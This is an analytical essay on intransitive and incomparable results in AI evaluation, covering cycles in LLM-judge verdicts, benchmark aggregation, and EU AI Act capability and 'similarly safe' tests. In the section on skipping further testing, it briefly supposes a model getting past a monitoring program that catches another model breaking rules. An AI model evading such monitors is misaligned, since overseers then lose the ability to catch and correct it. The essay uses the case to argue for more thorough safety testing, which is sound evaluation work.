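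The judge may instead be consistent on every prompt but prefer different models on different prompts. The totals can then form a cycle even if every verdict is right, as in Condorcet's paradox, with prompts as the voters.

The sum of the three win rates sometimes rules out this second explanation. A consistent ranking can contain at most two of the three wins "A over B", "B over C" and "C over A". If the judge is consistent on every prompt, and all three pairs meet on the same prompts, the win rates add up to at most 200%. Three win rates of 70% add up to 210%, so the judge must have chosen all three wins on at least a tenth of the prompts. Three win rates of 60% add up to only 180%, which a consistent judge can produce.

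### One time in four

Luck is the third source of cycles. If three models are equally good and a fair coin decides each pair, there are eight equally likely outcomes. Six are rankings and two are cycles, one in each direction, so the chance of a cycle is one in four. Ten equal models form 120 groups of three, and about 30 would be cycles.

Collecting more votes doesn't lower this figure. With 1,001 votes per pair instead of one, two equal models are still equally likely to win the majority. The extra votes help by showing that each majority is too narrow to count as a real difference between the models.

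If the three models do have an order and each verdict agrees with it with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of a cycle is p(1 − p). This is the sum of the probabilities for the cycle's two directions: p²(1 − p) for the one that needs two right verdicts and one wrong, and p(1 − p)² for the one that needs one right and two wrong. A judge that errs on one pair in ten would produce a cycle on 9% of prompts.

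The chance level for the totals also depends on whether the pairs share prompts. It is one in four when each pair meets on different prompts. If all three pairs meet on the same prompts, and a consistent judge ranks the three models at random on each, it falls to about 9% for a large number of prompts, because no single prompt can produce all three wins in the circle. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* proves, for voters with random rankings, that the chance stays above a fixed positive level however many of them vote.

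### GPT-4-Turbo as the judge

*Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Xu, Ruis and colleagues, 2025) provides the most detailed measurements. It studies AlpacaEval, a widely used test of how well models follow instructions, with 805 prompts. A judge model compares each model's answers with those of a fixed baseline model, GPT-4-Turbo, and the share of wins determines the ranking.

The researchers used two judges, GPT-4-Turbo and the weaker GPT-3.5-Turbo. Models that judge answers often favour the first or the second one shown, so the researchers presented every pair in both orders. They asked each judge twice per order and averaged the four results into a probability that one answer is better.

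Their first measure is the percentage of prompts on which the three verdicts violate transitivity. A probability between 47.5% and 52.5% counts as a tie. Each of the three pairs can end in a win, a loss or a tie, which gives 27 combinations. Of these, 14 violate transitivity, but only two are cycles of three wins. The other 12 are cases such as A beating B and B beating C while A ties with C. *TrustJudge* (2025) also counts this pattern as a "circular" inconsistency. Xu and colleagues also report the percentages without the tie band. Almost every verdict is then a win or a loss, and the only violations left are cycles.

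| Models compared | GPT-4-Turbo, ties included | GPT-4-Turbo, cycles only | GPT-3.5-Turbo, ties included | GPT-3.5-Turbo, cycles only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong, middling, weak | 3.98% | 0.25% | 21.37% | 1.12% |
| Strong, two middling | 5.96% | 1.24% | 22.48% | 0.25% |
| Two middling, weak | 3.98% | 0.99% | 22.86% | 1.86% |
| Three middling | 8.45% | 2.86% | 20.87% | 1.99% |

The strong model is GPT-4o and the weak one is Mistral 7B. The middling models each won between 22% and 30% of their comparisons with AlpacaEval's baseline.

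With GPT-4-Turbo as the judge, both percentages are highest for the three closely matched models. Even for these models, its preferences formed a cycle on only 23 of the 805 prompts, whereas coin flips would have produced about 200.

*Can LLMs Rank?* (2026) summarizes recent studies as finding that intransitivity is common and worse for weaker judges. In the figures from Xu and colleagues, the claim about weaker judges depends on counting ties. GPT-3.5-Turbo has far more violations than GPT-4-Turbo when ties count, but without ties it has fewer cycles in two of the four groups.

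A low rate of cycles is also poor evidence that a judge is good. A judge that always picks the longer answer never produces a cycle, because length puts all answers on a single scale. For GPT-3.5-Turbo, swapping the order of the two answers reversed at least one of the three verdicts on more than 96% of prompts. Averaging over both orders cancels most of that effect, and Xu and colleagues suggest that the small preferences left over come from other fixed biases, such as a bias toward long answers.

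Their second measure, soft non-transitivity deviation, uses the sizes of the preferences. For each pair of models, the researchers use the Bradley–Terry model to predict the judge's preference from the other two pairs, then average the three gaps between predicted and actual preference. The average is zero exactly when the curl from the previous section is zero, so it detects leads that don't add up, whether or not there is a cycle. It ranges from 0.11 to 0.14 for GPT-4-Turbo and is about 0.26 in all four groups for GPT-3.5-Turbo.

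### How much is due to the order of the answers?

Xu and colleagues call a prompt consistent if all three verdicts stay the same when the answers swap places. For the three middling models, with GPT-4-Turbo as the judge, 217 of the 805 prompts were consistent. Only one of the 68 violations occurred on a consistent prompt, so the violation rate was 0.5% on those prompts and 11% on the rest.

The researchers conclude that position bias contributes to non-transitivity but is not its only cause. Its contribution is well supported, although part of the difference may arise because some answers are close in quality. Swapping the order of two answers is most likely to change the verdict when they are about equally good, and such answers also produce more cycles by chance. The evidence that position bias is not the only cause comes from a single prompt in this comparison.

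Their experiments with other instructions to the judge give it more support.

| Instructions to GPT-4-Turbo | Consistent prompts | Violations, ties included | Cycles | Cycles on consistent prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick the better answer | 217 | 68 | 23 | 1 |
| Use a checklist | 227 | 64 | 23 | 0 |
| Explain, then pick | 301 | 153 | 47 | 1 |
| Explain, using a checklist | 268 | 177 | 52 | 5 |

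Asking the judge to explain itself first made its verdicts less sensitive to order but doubled the number of cycles, so sensitivity to order cannot fully explain the cycles. The checklist alone made almost no difference. The researchers let the judge declare ties only when it also explained itself. Allowing ties had no consistent effect on violations with ties included, which fell from 153 to 144 without the checklist and rose from 177 to 193 with it.

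Showing the answers in both orders also worked better for GPT-4-Turbo than picking an order at random, reducing violations by 17% to 44%. The reduction was smallest for the three middling models.

### From single prompts to whole models

Xu and colleagues then had GPT-4-Turbo compare 20 models in every pairing. They found a few cycles on single prompts, but none among the 1,140 groups of three models when they averaged the judge's preferences over all the prompts.

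A cycle appeared when they used one call per comparison, with the answers in random order. Qwen1.5-72B beat Yi-34B, Yi-34B beat Claude 3 Opus, and Claude 3 Opus beat Qwen1.5-72B. The researchers treat this as evidence that swapping the answers and repeating calls make the judge more consistent. That may be true, but the three models are also almost equally strong. Their Elo ratings from the full comparison are 1168, 1169 and 1180, which imply win rates between 50% and 52%, and the standard error of a win rate over 805 prompts can be almost two percentage points. If verdicts are independent, three equal models form a cycle by chance about a quarter of the time, so chance alone could explain this one.

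The rankings nevertheless depended on the baseline. The researchers used each of the 20 models as the baseline in turn. Only 20% of the models had the same position in all 20 rankings, and on average, two rankings agreed on the positions of 61% of the models.

There were no cycles between whole models, so cycles can't explain why the ranking changes with the baseline. The ranking can also change because the sizes of the models' leads are inconsistent with each other. GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-4o each won half of their comparisons with the other, so they tie if either is the baseline. But GPT-4-Turbo won 72% of its comparisons with Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4o won 68%, so GPT-4-Turbo is ahead if Claude 3 Opus is the baseline.

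### What a round robin gains

As a remedy, Xu and colleagues propose comparing every model with every other and fitting Bradley–Terry ratings to all the results. They evaluated this method by how well its ranking agreed with that of Chatbot Arena, a website where people put a prompt to two unnamed models and vote for the better answer. They also tested a version of each method that corrects for the judge's preference for long answers.

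The Kendall correlation, one of the two measures of agreement, is the share of model pairs in the same order in both rankings minus the share in the opposite order. Twenty models form 190 pairs, so the correlation is easy to convert into a count of pairs.

| Ranking method | Kendall correlation | Pairs in the same order as in Chatbot Arena |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed baseline | 63.2% | 155 |
| Round robin | 68.4% | 160 |
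| Fixed baseline, corrected for length | 82.1% | 173 |
| Round robin, corrected for length | 86.3% | 177 |

The round robin put four or five more pairs in the right order, while the correction for length put 17 or 18 more. The judge's preference for long answers was therefore a much bigger obstacle to matching human votes than the fixed baseline. The Spearman correlation shows the same pattern, rising from 95.0% to 96.4% for the length-corrected rankings.

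In a round robin, adding a model to a leaderboard of 20 takes about 20 sets of comparisons instead of one. The researchers' alternative repeatedly matches the new model with the one whose current rating is closest to its own. It needs about five sets and agreed with the human ranking almost as well. Both schemes average over many opponents, so no single opponent decides the order, but neither removes cycles, and the ratings still depend on which models take part.

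### Human votes in Chatbot Arena

A limited search for work from 2025 and 2026 found no published count of cycles in Chatbot Arena's human votes, though one may exist. The leaderboard cannot show cycles because it gives each model a single rating. An analyst would need the win rate for each pair of models to find them.

Even a well-established cycle in those win rates would be hard to trace to its source. Different people vote on different prompts, so the data rarely include one person's judgments of three models' answers to the same question. Voters with different tastes can produce a cycle even if each is consistent. Prompts that favour different models can also produce one. Xu and colleagues add that human biases may make an individual's preferences non-transitive.

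The 200% limit applies to Chatbot Arena if all pairs draw on the same population of voters and prompts, but it is of little help for closely matched models. If none of the three win rates in a cycle is above two-thirds, their sum stays within the limit, and some mixture of consistent voters would produce the same figures. The aggregate win rates alone then cannot show that any voter was inconsistent.

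### When the models judge one another

In the Generalized Turing Test, the models being compared are also the judges. Model B talks to an unknown partner, which is either another copy of B or model A imitating B, and guesses which. If B's rate of correct guesses exceeds one half by no more than a chosen threshold, A passes and counts as at least as capable as B.

This relation is provably transitive under a very strong condition. If A's imitation of B is statistically close to B in every possible conversation, and B's imitation of C is equally close to C, then A can imitate C to within the sum of the two distances. Two passes within 0.1 therefore guarantee only a pass within 0.2, so the chain can still fail at a threshold of 0.1. A second proof doesn't require A to be close to B in every conversation, but assumes instead that B sometimes runs the test for C while judging A. None of the models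 in the experiments did this.

The test covered nine models, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, with ten trials for each ordered pair. A violation was any case where A passed against B and B passed against C, but A failed against C. The number of violations need not fall steadily as the threshold rises. There are none if no pair passes or if every pair passes, but in between, each new pass can remove one violation and create another.

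Such a violation is a missing link, but not necessarily a cycle. It may also be due to chance, since with so few trials the standard error of B's advantage over guessing can be as high as 0.11. The judge also changes along the chain, because B judges A's imitation of B while C judges A's imitation of C.

The designers also gave each model a score that averages its success at imitating and at detecting imitators. The resulting order broadly agreed with outside rankings, including Chatbot Arena's, and the leading model families were near the top. But averages always produce an order, so the agreement doesn't show that the relation behind them is transitive.

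Using one fixed judge for all the comparisons removes one source of violations. If that judge also asks the same questions whichever model it is looking for, the distances add up again without requiring closeness in every conversation. But the scores then depend on the judge. Claude Opus 4.6 ranked GPT-5.4 above Gemini 3.1 Pro, while DeepSeek V3.2 ranked Gemini slightly higher. Gemini, as a judge, called almost everything an imitation, so it barely separated the other models.

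### A design that finds the source

To trace a cycle to its source, an evaluator first has to keep one prompt and three answers fixed and have the same judge compare each pair many times, in both orders. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) defines a judge's consistency as how stable its verdicts are when the question, answers, instructions and settings stay the same. A judge that decided by coin flip would give ten identical verdicts on a pair about once in 500 attempts.

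At a temperature of zero, which removes most randomness, a language model may repeat a verdict simply because it received the same text. Swapping the order of the answers or rewording the instructions is then a better test than asking again.

The second step is to look for cycles within each prompt before combining results across prompts. *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability* (2026) measures cycles one document at a time. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) measures the two kinds of inconsistency separately. One measure is how often a verdict changes when the two answers swap places. The other is the smallest number of verdicts that would have to change for all the judge's verdicts on a question to form a ranking, with ties allowed.

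Only then should the evaluator add up the verdicts, using the same prompts for every pair, and repeat the whole comparison on new prompts.

| What the evaluator finds | Likely source of the cycle |
|---|---|
| Verdicts on a fixed prompt change when repeated or swapped | Unstable judge |
| Verdicts on a fixed prompt are stable and form a cycle | The judge's criteria |
| Each prompt gives a ranking, and the totals form a cycle that recurs on new prompts | Prompts that favour different models |
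| The totals form a cycle that disappears on new prompts | Chance |

With human voters, the same person would have to compare all three answers. Otherwise a difference between people can look like one person's inconsistency.

The data from Xu and colleagues contain a few candidates for the second row. When GPT-4-Turbo explained itself and used a checklist, its preferences formed a cycle on five prompts, even though all its verdicts stayed the same when the answers swapped positions. Those five prompts involve only 15 comparisons, so it would be easy to repeat each one dozens of times, with reworded instructions, to find out whether the cycles are stable.

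## What does each failure do to the claim that one system is more capable?

An evaluator who finds incomparable systems or a cycle still has to decide what to say about the systems. The two failures affect each of five common kinds of capability claim differently.

### "A is more capable than B"

If each system leads on some task, the claim that one is more capable is incomplete. Naming the task completes it ("A is more capable at coding"), as does naming the weight of each task ("A is more capable for an office whose work is four-fifths coding"). If A dominates B, the claim is already complete, because A ranks higher under every set of positive weights.

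Dominance is transitive, so if A dominates B and B dominates C, then A dominates C. The same holds for comparisons that all use one fixed set of weights, but not for comparisons on different tasks. If A is better than B at coding and B is better than C at translation, we can't infer how A compares with C.

In a cycle of direct contests, "A beats B" is true but describes only that pairing. A more general claim has to specify a pool of opponents and how often A meets each of them. However reliable the results are, we can't infer that A beats C because A beats B and B beats C. Systems can still be ranked by average win rate if they all face the same pool in the same proportions, since each system then has a single number.

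### "A is the most capable system"

Calling system A "the most capable" can mean that it ranks above every other system, or only that no system ranks above it. The two meanings are equivalent in a complete ranking without ties, but not when some systems are incomparable. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 each scored higher than the other on one benchmark, so neither is the most capable in the first sense, though both could be in the second. "No system we tested dominates A" is a safe claim, but with enough tests it is true of nearly every system.

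Even the second meaning of "more capable" fails among the members of a cycle. But an evaluator can still call a system outside the cycle the best against the field if it beats the whole field.

### "Each release improves on the last"

Suppose a developer releases four versions of a model.

| Release | Coding | Translation | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Second | 70 | 55 | 62.5 |
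| Third | 80 | 50 | 65 |
| Fourth | 90 | 45 | 67.5 |

The average score rises with every release, yet a translator who upgraded each time now has a system that scores 15 points lower on translation. This could not happen if each release dominated the one before.

The claim becomes weaker still if the developer changes the tests between releases. Suppose one model scores 70 on coding and 50 on translation, and another has the reverse scores. The developer could replace the first with the second using tests that are mostly translation, then switch back using tests that are mostly coding. It could truthfully announce a higher score each time, yet end up with the model it started with. Changing how much each skill counts can therefore produce the same loop among incomparable systems that cyclic dominance produces. Evaluators have to replace tests that have become too easy, so a developer who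 makes this claim should run the old model on the new tests.

Cyclic contests can produce a loop even if the test never changes, as the AlphaGo versions and Zen showed. The claim that a new release is more capable then needs results against all the earlier releases.

### "One developer leads another"

This claim compares sets of models. Suppose one company offers a coding model that scores 90 on coding and 30 on translation, and a translation model that scores 30 on coding and 90 on translation. Its rival offers a single model that scores 80 on both. The first company has the highest score on each task, but the rival's model has the highest average, 80 against 60 for each specialist. A customer who can send each job to the right specialist should choose the first company, and a customer who wants only one model should probably choose the rival.

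A stricter version of the claim avoids this ambiguity by saying that company A leads company B if, for each of B's models, A has a model that dominates it. This relation is transitive because dominance is transitive. But it will rarely hold between two companies of similar strength on a dozen tests.

In cyclic contests, which side leads can depend on who moves last. If two companies can each build systems that beat one another like rock, paper and scissors, the company that chooses second can always win by picking the system that beats the other's choice. The attackers that beat KataGo had a similar advantage, because they trained against fixed copies of it.

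### "B needs no further testing, because it is less capable than A, which passed"

A mistake about this claim matters more than a mistake about the other four, because it ends the testing of a model that may be dangerous. Suppose two models take three tests, one of which measures how much a model helps with dangerous biology. A model passes if it scores below 30 on that test.

| Model | Coding | Mathematics | Dangerous biology | Average |
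|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 80 | 20 | 63.3 |
| B | 60 | 50 | 45 | 51.7 |

B is less capable on average, but it fails the test that A passed.

B's lower average limits how high its biology score can be. With equal weights, that score must be less than A's biology score plus A's leads on the other tests, which here comes to 20 + 30 + 30 = 80. The further B trails in coding and mathematics, the higher this limit is. If the average leaves out dangerous biology, it sets no limit on B's capability there. Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren (2025), in *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models*, likewise warn that coding benchmarks would not help to assess "bio" capabilities.

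A low overall score is still some evidence that a model's dangerous ability is low. Suppose the two are normally distributed and have a correlation of 0.79, the average between benchmarks in Zhu's data. The model with the lower overall score would then have the higher dangerous ability in about one in five random pairs. The overall score may help an evaluator decide which model to test first, but it is a poor reason to leave the other untested.

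If A dominates B on a set of tests that includes one for the dangerous ability, the inference is sound for that test. But establishing dominance requires giving B that test, which the claim was supposed to make unnecessary. An evaluator who wants to skip the test needs another reason to expect B to score lower, such as B being a smaller model trained on the same data with the same methods.

A cycle breaks the inference differently. Suppose A passed because a monitoring program usually caught it breaking the rules. Even if A usually beats B in direct contests, B may still get past the monitor. KataGo beat strong human players but lost to an attacker that amateurs could beat, so a defence that stops strong opponents may not stop a weak one.

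| Claim | If the systems are incomparable | If direct contests form a cycle |
|---|---|---|
| A is more capable than B | Name the tasks or weights. Dominance claims chain. | Name the opponents. Wins do not chain. |
| A is the most capable system | Say that no tested system dominates A. | Name the field, and check that A beats all of it. |
| Each release improves on the last | Keep the tests and weights fixed, and report any losses. | Test each release against all the earlier ones. |
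| One developer leads another | Say whether the claim concerns single models or the best on each task. | Name the models that met, and say who could adapt to whom. |
| B needs no further testing | Compare the dangerous ability itself. | Test B against the opponent that A faced. |

(A cycle that comes from counting tasks needs the first kind of repair, because an evaluator can go back to the scores and weight them.)

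### "The most advanced" models in EU law

The first two claims also appear in legislation. The EU AI Act places extra duties on general-purpose AI models with "systemic risk", and a model can qualify by having "high-impact capabilities". The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) reprints the definition of these as capabilities that "match or exceed the capabilities recorded in the most advanced" general-purpose models.

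Applying this definition takes two comparisons, one to decide which models are the most advanced and another to decide whether a given model matches them. The five invented systems from earlier show how much the answers depend on how one interprets the definition. Their coding and translation scores were 80/60 for Ash, 50/90 for Beech, 70/50 for Cedar, 40/40 for Elm and 95/20 for Fir.

| Possible reading of the definition | Systems that qualify |
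|---|---|
| Equals the best recorded score on every task | None |
| Equals the best recorded score on at least one task | Beech, Fir |
| No other system dominates it | Ash, Beech, Fir |
| Has at least the same average as a reference system, here Cedar | Ash, Beech, Cedar |

The first reading can hardly be right, since even the most advanced systems would fail it. The second and third need only task-by-task comparisons. The fourth needs a capability scale and excludes Fir, the best coder of the five.

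The choice between these readings is largely up to the regulator. The Commission keeps broad leeway in deciding whether a model matches the most advanced ones, according to the legal commentary *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025).

The Act also has a simpler rule that presumes a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, the basic steps of computer arithmetic. Training computation puts all models on one scale, but it doesn't measure what they can do.

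Hobbhahn and colleagues worked out a version of the fourth reading in a study for the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's science service. (The study does not represent the Commission's position.) They ran a principal component analysis on the benchmark scores of more than 30 models and took the first component as a measure of general capability. With each result written as a fraction between 0 and 1, their example formula multiplies the four results by these weights, adds them up and subtracts 5.25:

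| Benchmark | Subject | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | General knowledge | 2.60 |
| GPQA-diamond | Hard science questions | 3.27 |
| MATH-level-5 | Mathematics | 2.30 |
| HumanEval | Short programming tasks | 1.98 |

A model has high-impact capabilities if it scores at least as high as a reference model. The researchers used GPT-4o, which scored 0.99, as the reference, but they leave the actual choice of reference model to the regulator.

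They also propose screening out weaker models early to save money. A model that scores below 65% on MMLU-Pro does not count as high-impact, whatever its other results. The next step also rules out models with low scores on the science and mathematics tests. These cut-offs are illustrative, but they can reverse the formula's ranking, as two invented models show.

| Model | MMLU-Pro | GPQA-diamond | MATH-level-5 | HumanEval | Score |
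|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 64% | 60% | 75% | 92% | 1.92 |
| Second | 72% | 48% | 55% | 90% | 1.24 |

One model can have a higher score than another yet be excluded by a screening that the other passes. This reversal can happen only between incomparable models, because a model that dominates another passes every cut-off that the other passes and also gets a higher score.

Hobbhahn and colleagues recommend updating the benchmarks and the threshold every six months. The threshold should separate the least capable of the "most advanced" models from the most capable of the rest, which again assumes a complete ranking. A model could drop out of the class without changing, though that fits a definition based on the most advanced models of the day.

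### "Similarly safe or safer"

The Code of Practice contains a legal test similar to the fifth claim. Developers who sign it agree to publish a summary of their safety report on a model if needed to assess or reduce systemic risk, unless the model counts as "similarly safe or safer". They must also bring in qualified outside evaluators. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), this duty does not apply if the developer has already shown the model to be comparably safe or cannot find an evaluator after reasonable efforts.

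These exemptions rely on an order of safety, which need not match the order of capability. The Code defines a "similar model" as one with materially similar "capabilities, propensities, and affordances", so a low average score is not enough to qualify. According to *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* on Kris Yotam's wiki, a secondary source, the test for similar safety is comparable performance on benchmarks and similar features such as architecture. If "comparable performance" meant a similar average, the problem in the dangerous-biology example would arise. Comparing models test by test, including on the dangerous abilities, would avoid it.

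*The EU Code of Practice*, a talk about the Code, gives the example of a developer that trains Opus, Sonnet and Haiku (Anthropic's large, medium and small models) at the same time. The developer shows that Opus is safe and applies similar protections to Sonnet. A shared origin is a better reason to expect similar behaviour than a lower overall score, although the developer could still have trained the smaller model more heavily in one dangerous skill.

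Another weakness of "similar" is that it isn't transitive. Suppose the tested model scores 20 on dangerous biology, the limit is 30, and models within three points of each other count as similar. If each new model scores two points more than the last and developers compare it only with its predecessor, the sixth new model still counts as similar even though it scores 32, above the limit. Comparing every new model with the tested one prevents this. "Safer" is transitive for a single risk, but a model may be safer than another in biology and more dangerous in cybersecurity. Calling a model safer across several risks requires either dominance, meaning it is at least as safe on every risk and safer on at least one, or weights for the risks.

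When the Code compares models, "model" means a single version, because versions can differ in their tools and safeguards. A result for A with safeguards on is therefore weak evidence about B without safeguards.

A companion study published by the Joint Research Centre proposes using safety benchmarks alongside capability triggers to identify systemic risk. This at least keeps the safety and capability orders separate, though the study describes safety benchmarks as still in development.

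### Three ways to report results

An evaluator can avoid most of these problems by publishing the full profile, with each test's conditions, score and margin of error. Readers can then apply their own weights or check the one ability they care about. But a full profile is long, and many readers will just average the scores.

A shorter option is to list the undominated systems. This suits a buyer who hasn't decided how to weight the tests, provided the evaluator also names the tests and the systems compared. The list grows as tests are added, and it does not help a buyer choose among the systems on it.

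For contests, the evaluator can publish a table of win rates against a named pool of opponents. An average win rate should come with the share of games played against each opponent.

### A procedure that ends in a shortlist

Some readers will still want a winner. Gordienko and colleagues propose a procedure for cases where each measure has one vote. The evaluator first checks for conditions that guarantee a transitive majority, such as single-peaked rankings. If none holds, three steps follow:

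1. Compare every pair by majority, and publish the ranking if it is complete and transitive.
2. Otherwise, look for one system that beats all the others.
3. If there is none, find the smallest group in which every member beats everyone outside it, and publish the group together with the conflicting results inside it.

The group in the third step is called the Smith set, and there is only one. If two groups each beat all their outsiders and neither contained the other, a system found only in the first would have to both beat and lose to a system found only in the second, which is impossible. To find the group, an evaluator can start with the system that has the most wins, add every system that a member fails to beat, and repeat until there are none left to add.

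Gordienko and colleagues tried the procedure on the OpenML results for seven classifiers, with accuracy, training time and prediction time as the three voters.

| Result | Data sets (of 80) |
|---|---|
| Complete ranking | 40 |
| No complete ranking, but one classifier beats all the others | 21 |
| No overall winner, but a shortlist of fewer than seven | 18 |
| No shortlist | 1 |

The procedure therefore found a single winner on 61 of the 80 data sets, although only half had a full ranking. But two of the three votes measure speed, so a fast but inaccurate classifier can win. When the result is a shortlist, the researchers suggest choosing from it according to the purpose, for instance by taking the most accurate classifier.

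A single winner is also less sensitive to chance than a full ranking. On the language-model exam MMLU, the researchers resampled the questions in the cases with a transitive majority. The original winner still beat every other model in 87% of the samples on average, while the full ranking stayed the same in 76%.

But the shortlist can include a dominated system. Suppose X (80/60/40), Y (40/80/60) and Z (60/40/80) form a cycle on three tests, and a fourth system, W, scores 79/59/39. X dominates W, but W beats Z on two of the three tests, so the smallest group that beats all outsiders contains all four systems, even though nobody has a reason to choose W over X. The procedure can also leave out undominated systems, because a system that loses most of its votes may still be the most accurate. An evaluator should therefore remove dominated systems from the shortlist and publish the scores next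 to it.

### Nash averaging

The choice of opponents can determine which system ranks first, so Balduzzi and colleagues devised a method for calculating which opponents to use. They imagine a game in which two players each choose a mix of systems, such as half A and half B. A system drawn from one mix meets a system drawn from the other, and the payoff is the log-odds of winning. At least one mix, called a Nash equilibrium, is never beaten on average by any other mix. If there are several, the method uses the most evenly spread one. Each system's Nash average is its average log-odds of winning against that mix.

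For Rock, Paper and Scissors, the mix is a third of each, and all three have a Nash average of zero. Adding a second copy of Scissors would change their Elo ratings but not their Nash averages, because the two copies would share one third of the mix. If one system beats all the others, it makes up the whole mix, and the others' Nash averages measure how well they do against it.

Small changes in the data can make the Nash average jump. The following case comes from an example by Balduzzi and colleagues.

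| | A beats B | B beats C | A beats C | Nash average of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 82% | 82% | 49.5% | 0 |
| After | 82% | 82% | 50.5% | −1.51 |

Before the change, the three systems form a cycle and tie. Afterwards, A beats both others and makes up the whole mix, so B falls far behind even though its own results have hardly changed.

The method also works for tests, with one side picking a mix of systems and the other picking the mix of tasks that is hardest for them. Balduzzi and colleagues applied this to 20 players, including a human, on 54 Atari games. The human tied for first, and the researchers concluded that programs had not yet shown better-than-human performance. In their view, the collection contains too many games that suit current programs.

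The first of Lanctot and colleagues' three objections to Nash averaging is that it needs scores on a common scale. On raw Atari scores, it would put all its weight on one game, Skiing, because that game's scores are large negative numbers.

The second is that it ignores most of the tasks. With rescaled scores for eight programs, it used four of the 54 games and produced a four-way tie for first. On AgentBench, it used two of the eight tasks and gave 86.5% of the weight to web shopping, the only task where GPT-4 did not come first. GPT-4 then tied with GPT-3.5-turbo.

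Lanctot and colleagues' third objection is that the result depends on which systems are included. When they added a human and a random player to the eight Atari programs, the method again used four games, only one of which it had used before.

Balduzzi and colleagues accept some of this criticism. They write that their method is only as good as its data and takes control away from the user. In effect, it measures performance on the hardest mix of tasks, which may be the right measure for someone who expects an adversary. But a translation agency wants to know how well a system translates and has no use for a weighting that depends on which other systems took the tests.

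Lanctot and colleagues prefer maximal lotteries, a voting method that solves a similar game using the number of tasks by which one system leads another. It needs only rankings, not a common scale, and users can still give more votes to the tasks they care about. It gives X, Y and Z a third of the weight each and W none, so it leaves out the dominated system that remained in the shortlist. The weights can also change abruptly. If X overtook Y on one more test, X would beat every other system and get all the weight.
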